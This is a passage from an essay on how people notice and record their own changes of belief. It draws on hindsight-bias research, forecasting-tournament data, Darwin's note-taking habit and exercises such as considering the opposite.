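By the summer she may feel that she had seen the closure coming since February, but her log shows that about a month before the shop closed, she was 0.86 sure it would survive. Her January note helps too. When the hours changed, she might have told herself that every shop cuts its hours in winter, but if she had believed that in January, she probably wouldn't have listed shorter hours as a warning sign.

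A string of small changes in one direction in a log can look like slow learning even when the changes are correct. If nothing had happened and the risk of closure was the same every month, her credence should have risen from 0.90 to 0.95 by the end of March and 0.98 by the end of May, because there was less time left for the shop to fail. (The table leaves this out to keep the sums simple.) These small rises balance the small chance of a sudden drop to zero.

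The case for keeping a log is that people remember their predictions badly. In Fischhoff and Beyth's experiment on President Nixon's trips abroad, as described by the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, people later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened. They remembered giving lower probabilities than they had to events they believed had not happened, though this bias was smaller. About 84 percent of participants showed the bias, and it was stronger after three to six months than after two weeks. A written record should therefore matter most for questions that take months to settle. But nobody seems to have tested whether people who keep logs notice more of their revisions than people who don't.

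Keeping a notebook of estimates may also have a drawback. Hessler's students changed their minds less when an experimenter had just read their earlier answers back to them. A private notebook isn't read aloud, but a person who sees "0.90" in it every week may still grow attached to that estimate.

Scientists do something similar when they preregister a study by publishing their predictions and methods before they collect the data. In *Considering Alternative Outcomes of Research*, Munnich, Adolfo and colleagues (2023) preregistered the prediction that people who knew a study's result would find it harder to imagine a different one. Among 112 online workers the ratings leaned the other way, and among 166 psychology students there was no significant difference. The researchers could easily have invented a reason for the first result, such as that people who already know what happened have more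 attention to spare for the alternatives. Because their prediction was on record, they had to report that it had failed.

The number itself may also help, if it makes people less sure than they would otherwise be. Fischer and Fleming review research on metacognition, or how well people can tell when they are right and when they are wrong, in *Why metacognition matters in politically contested domains*. In simple laboratory tasks, people who were very confident in a first decision used later evidence that supported it but not evidence against it. Bayes' rule does not justify this, because the same evidence should shift a very confident person's log odds as far as anyone else's. In another study, climate sceptics were worse than others at judging their own accuracy on an unrelated visual task, and less likely to update on new evidence about the climate.

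People who know the limits of their knowledge seem to be somewhat more open to correction. Fischer and Fleming say that the effects in politically contested areas tend to be small, and that researchers still disagree about whether training can improve this kind of insight. Writing down a confidence level, such as 0.90, is therefore not guaranteed to make a person more aware of their limits.

### What the best forecasters do

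Forecasting tournaments are the largest source of data on people who record their credences over time. In *Small steps to accuracy*, Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020) studied 515 people in the Good Judgment Project, which competed in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence agency from 2011 to 2015. The forecasters worked alone on 481 questions about world affairs and could change their probabilities at any time until a question closed, typically after about three months.

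The score for a yes-or-no question was

Brier score = 2 × (1 − probability given to the correct answer)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. The woman's January estimate of a 0.10 probability of closure would score 1.62, and her 18 April estimate of 0.67 would score 0.22.

Atanasov and colleagues divided the forecasters by how often they revised and how large their revisions were. To avoid circularity, they sorted people on one set of questions and scored them on another.

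| Typical pattern of revision | Forecasters | Average Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Large and infrequent | 164 | 0.43 |
| Small and infrequent | 94 | 0.39 |
| Large and frequent | 93 | 0.37 |
| Small and frequent | 164 | 0.29 |

"Frequent" updating here means only a few forecasts per question. The average forecaster made two, the original and one revision. The "superforecasters", the top 2 percent, who worked in teams after earning the title, made only about five. The lesson is to look again every few weeks rather than to revise daily.

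The frequency and size of revisions seem to matter for different reasons. People who revised often were no more accurate than others at the start of a question, but more accurate by the end. They also logged in more and clicked on more news links. People who made small revisions were more accurate from the start, so they had less to correct.

Telling people to make smaller revisions would probably not help. Atanasov and colleagues recalculated everyone's final forecasts as if each revision had been up to 30 percent smaller, and the scores got worse by as much as 4 percent. About 65 percent of forecasters would have done better with larger revisions, although the average gain was tiny. Forecasters who tended to re-enter the same number were also slightly less accurate.

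Each year the project's organisers randomly assigned about half of the new forecasters to an hour of training on using base rates, combining sources and updating on new information. The trained group was 8 to 10 percent more accurate over the season. Its revisions were 12 percent smaller and 15 percent more frequent, though the difference in frequency was not statistically significant.

An hour of training improved a year of forecasts, which is impressive. But the tournament measured accuracy, not whether people knew that their view had changed. The organisers recorded everyone's forecasts, so there was no group without a record to compare them with. Most of the questions were also about foreign affairs, in which the mostly American forecasters had little personal stake.

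Atanasov and colleagues think the best forecasters experience the task as "a long sequence of slight surprises". If so, good updating may be especially hard to notice. The superforecasters' average revision was 11 percentage points, and a person can move that far several times without feeling that they were wrong. Someone who learns this way needs a record of their past views more than someone who changes abruptly from one certainty to another.

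### Catching the evidence as it arrives

A log is useful only if it includes contrary evidence. In *The Autobiography of Charles Darwin* (1958), Darwin says that for many years, whenever he came across a fact or thought that went against his general results, he made a note of it "without fail and at once", because he had found that such things were "far more apt to escape from the memory than favourable ones". He wrote that because of this habit, critics of *On the Origin of Species* raised very few objections that he had not at least noticed and tried to answer.

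The rule does not help with a fact that a person fails to notice. Darwin spent eleven years on experiments showing that plants grown from self-fertilised seed are smaller and weaker than plants from cross-fertilised seed. He admits that he came upon this by accident, and that the difference fully caught his attention only the second time he saw it.

The evidence for Darwin's rule of writing down contrary facts at once is his own testimony. He wrote most of it in his sixties about habits he had kept for decades, and people's memories of their past thinking are unreliable. People also don't always forget contrary facts. The astronomers whom Trickett and colleagues filmed kept returning to their odd gas cloud, although they had the picture in front of them. But the rule takes almost no effort, and it preserves an anomaly that a quick explanation might otherwise erase. The woman should probably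 write "window dark at eight" before she writes her explanation that the baker must be working at the back.

Yudkowsky advises watching for the feeling that an explanation does not quite fit. In the chest-pain story he ignored that feeling, and he writes in *Your Strength as a Rationalist* that the sense that something is "a little forced" is among the most important feelings a truth-seeker can have. This is plausible because an explanation invented on the spot is bound to fit the facts but may have been unlikely beforehand, and a feeling of strain may be how people sense this. They can check by asking how likely they would have thought the explanation the day before.

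Nobody seems to have measured how well the feeling that an explanation is forced predicts that it is wrong. That would require recording every explanation that felt forced and every one that didn't, then finding out how many in each group were wrong. A story about a forced explanation that proved false is weak evidence, because people rarely write about the ones that proved true.

Logan Strohl, who also writes on LessWrong, tries to train the noticing itself through a practice called naturalism, unrelated to the philosophical position of that name. *Look At What's In Front Of You* (Strohl, 2023) defines it as a method of directing attention to "the points in daily life where subjective experience intersects with crucial information". Strohl's premise is that people already have the experiences that would correct them but discard them because of their preconceptions. Progress is meant to be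 slow. Someone might begin by tapping their leg whenever one chosen kind of moment happens, and start carrying a notebook only when the tapping has become easy.

One blogger wanted to practise noticing when they realised they had made a mistake, but caught only one such moment in a day and reacted to it too late. The blogger then played the number puzzle 2048, where mistakes come much faster, and clicked a knitting counter after each misjudged move. Through this, the blogger realised how much they normally looked away from mistakes and learned to tell a bad decision from bad luck.

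For 35 days, a LessWrong user who worked in research pressed a counter on a phone whenever they noticed two of their beliefs in conflict. They did not count failures to understand something or conflicts they had already resolved. They counted 150 conflicts, and the weekly average rose in the third week and stayed up. The user first calculated that chance would produce such a rise only about four times in 1,000. A commenter pointed out that a single week is too short to establish a baseline and put the figure at about 83 in 1,000, and the user agreed.

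Even if the rise was real, the user might have become better at remembering to press the button or more eager to post a good result. The practical benefits they listed included a batch of cookies saved from a recipe with the wrong baking time. All of this is testimony from enthusiasts, and people who got nothing out of the same exercises had little reason to write about them.

### Picturing the world in which one is wrong

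In *Skill*, Yudkowsky describes a driver who should have reached the hotel by now and begins to wonder about a wrong turn. Turning back would be unpleasant, so the driver comes up with reasons to think the road is right. Yudkowsky and his colleague Anna Salamon deal with this by picturing being lost and continuing to drive. Another colleague, Michael Smith, pictures all four combinations of being lost or not and turning back or not.

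| | The road is right | The road is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The driver believes it is right | Arrives as planned | Drives further and further from the hotel |
| The driver believes it is wrong | Wastes five minutes asking for directions | Asks, turns round and gets there late |

A belief normally feels like a fact about the world. Imagining being on the wrong road while confident it is the right one lets a person see the belief as separate from the road. It also makes clear that believing the road is right won't make it so, which gives the person less reason to want to believe it. Smith thinks the practice helped him, and with repetition he could do it very quickly. Nobody reports a trial of the four-way version, but psychologists have tested a similar exercise.

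*Considering the opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) reports two experiments, with 150 participants in total, that prompted people to think about possibilities at odds with their beliefs. One examined how people judge new evidence on social issues, and the other how they test their impressions of someone's personality. Some participants got explicit instructions to consider the opposite, while others got materials that made the opposite easier to think of. Both approaches corrected bias more than telling people to be as fair and unbiased as possible.

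The result is useful because it compares considering the opposite with simply being told to be fair. Most people already think they are being fair, so telling them to be fair gives them nothing to do. When they consider the opposite, someone who has just read a study that supports their view can ask whether they would think its methods as sound if it had found the reverse.

Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer found that the method also reduces anchoring. Experts who were asked to list arguments against a number they had been given were less influenced by it in their estimates. That is encouraging, because experts might be expected to have thought of the counterarguments already.

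### Looking back

In their 1977 paper, Slovic and Fischhoff asked some people who had learned a study's result to explain how the opposite could have happened. According to Munnich and colleagues, these people still showed hindsight bias, but less of it. Chen and colleagues successfully replicated the experiment that demonstrated the bias, but FORRT's *On the psychology of experimental surprises* lists no other replication of the 1977 paper. There is therefore less evidence that this exercise reduces the bias than that the bias exists.

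Munnich and colleagues describe an experiment by Sanna and others about the war between the British and the Gurkhas. People who had to give two thoughts about a different outcome came to see that outcome as more likely, while those who had to give ten came to see it as less likely. They seem to have treated the difficulty of finding ten reasons as a sign that there weren't many. Hirt and others found that imagining a different winner of a basketball division helped only when the alternative was another strong team, and only among people who enjoy thinking hard. For those people, the benefit carried over to questions about American football and television comedies. So the advice would be to think of only one or two plausible ways that things could have gone differently.

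Munnich and colleagues found little hindsight bias in their own experiments. They suggest that this was because every participant had to explain an alternative outcome before rating how surprising the real one was. If they are right, this is further evidence that the method works. But they had no group that skipped the exercise, and with fewer than 60 people in a typical group, they could easily have missed a modest bias.

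Another method is to ask people to compare new evidence with what they already believe. *Thinking about Believing* reports a randomised trial of this by Allison O'Leary and Wesley Fletcher. They had 155 students rate, from 1 to 6, whether scientists should be able to modify human DNA, and then gave each a short passage arguing against their answer. Half answered questions about how the passage agreed or conflicted with their beliefs and how convincing it was. The other half answered questions about the passage's grammar and style.

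Students who reflected on their beliefs moved 0.82 points towards the passage's position, and those who thought about grammar moved 0.47. The difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055). In the first group, 43 percent moved towards the passage's position, compared with 35 percent in the second, a difference of about six people. O'Leary and Fletcher had expected the grammar group not to move at all. They suggest that questions about the wording made these students read the argument several times, or that students in both groups guessed what the experimenters wanted.

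The prompts may therefore have no effect, or a modest one that a larger trial would confirm. O'Leary and Fletcher had no group that read the passage without questions, and they did not check whether the changes lasted. They measured how much students changed their ratings, but not whether the students knew they had. To find that out, they would have had to ask everyone at the end what their first rating had been.

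### Did the change stick?

People can also believe they have changed their mind when they haven't, which a LessWrong writer calls a fake update. In the writer's example, someone loses an argument online, concedes the point, finds good reasons for the new view and feels pleased to be on the right side. By the next day, they hold their old view again. Perhaps their real objection sounded too silly to say aloud, or the other person's status made it awkward to disagree. The writer advises learning to recognise the reluctance that comes with such a concession, and admitting to oneself that one doesn't believe the new view.

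Later behaviour is a better test of whether a view has changed than a feeling is. If the woman says she accepts that the bakery has closed but still takes the old turning, she has not yet changed how she decides where to go. To test an opinion, a person can answer the question again a week later, without rereading the arguments, and compare the answer with the one in the log. Darwin also valued delay, because he thought that after a long interval an author can criticise his own work "almost as well as if it were that of another person."

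The writer's account of fake updates describes one person's habits, but there is firm evidence that changes of belief often fade, as they did for most of Swire-Thompson's participants in the month after they read the corrections. From the outside, a belief that someone never really gave up looks the same as one that they gave up and then slid back into. Someone who never gave up the belief needs to voice the objection they were hiding, while someone who slid back needs to reread the correction.

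*Map Errors* recommends treating an error that felt like an obvious truth as evidence that other seemingly obvious truths may also be wrong. To do this after changing their mind, a person has to remember that the old belief felt obvious, and that memory tends to fade.

### When noticing costs too much

All these methods can make people doubt things that are true. Nearly half of the surprising results that the biologists in Fugelsang's study followed up apparently did not recur, so a scientist who revised a theory after every surprise would often have done so needlessly. But noting an anomaly takes little effort and doesn't commit anyone to acting on it. The LessWrong user with the phone counter reported never having counted a confusion that turned out to be unimportant, but it was the user who judged which confusions were important.

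The more harm a mistake would do, the more false alarms are worth accepting. Suppose that a lost driver who keeps going wastes another 80 minutes, while stopping to ask takes five. Stopping is worthwhile if the probability of being lost is above 5 ÷ 80, or about 6 percent. A driver who always stopped at that level of doubt would be on the right road 15 times out of 16, and the policy would still be sensible. The same amount of checking would waste time if the worst possible outcome were a stale loaf of bread.

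Paying closer attention also means taking in more weak evidence, and Augenblick and colleagues found that people make too much of weak evidence. A person who logs every small sign could end up with a credence that swings more than it should. Something like this happened among the tournament forecasters, whose probabilities moved too much on average for the amount they were learning, except among those who revised in small steps. Among superforecasters, who already revised often, further revisions were less strongly linked to accuracy. It therefore seems wise to record every sign but reconsider the credence only occasionally, looking at all the new entries together.

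An argument can be harder to handle than an observation. A commenter on the post about fake updates objected that people often cannot tell a sound argument from a clever bad one, so the right response to an apparent refutation is usually to nod politely, think about it for a while and see whether experts change their minds. The post's writer conceded that some changes of mind take a lot of work. A person who drops a belief at every good point they can't immediately answer will end up agreeing with whoever argues best. But "I'll think about it" is also an easy excuse for never thinking about it, so anyone who takes the commenter's advice should put the argument in the log with a date for coming back to it.

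Nobody can examine every belief this way, so some decisions have to rest on untested beliefs. *Map Errors* suggests arranging a bold plan so that the outcome is still tolerable if the more conventional view is right. Someone who is sure that their new company cannot fail might keep a way back to an ordinary job and avoid borrowing from loan sharks.
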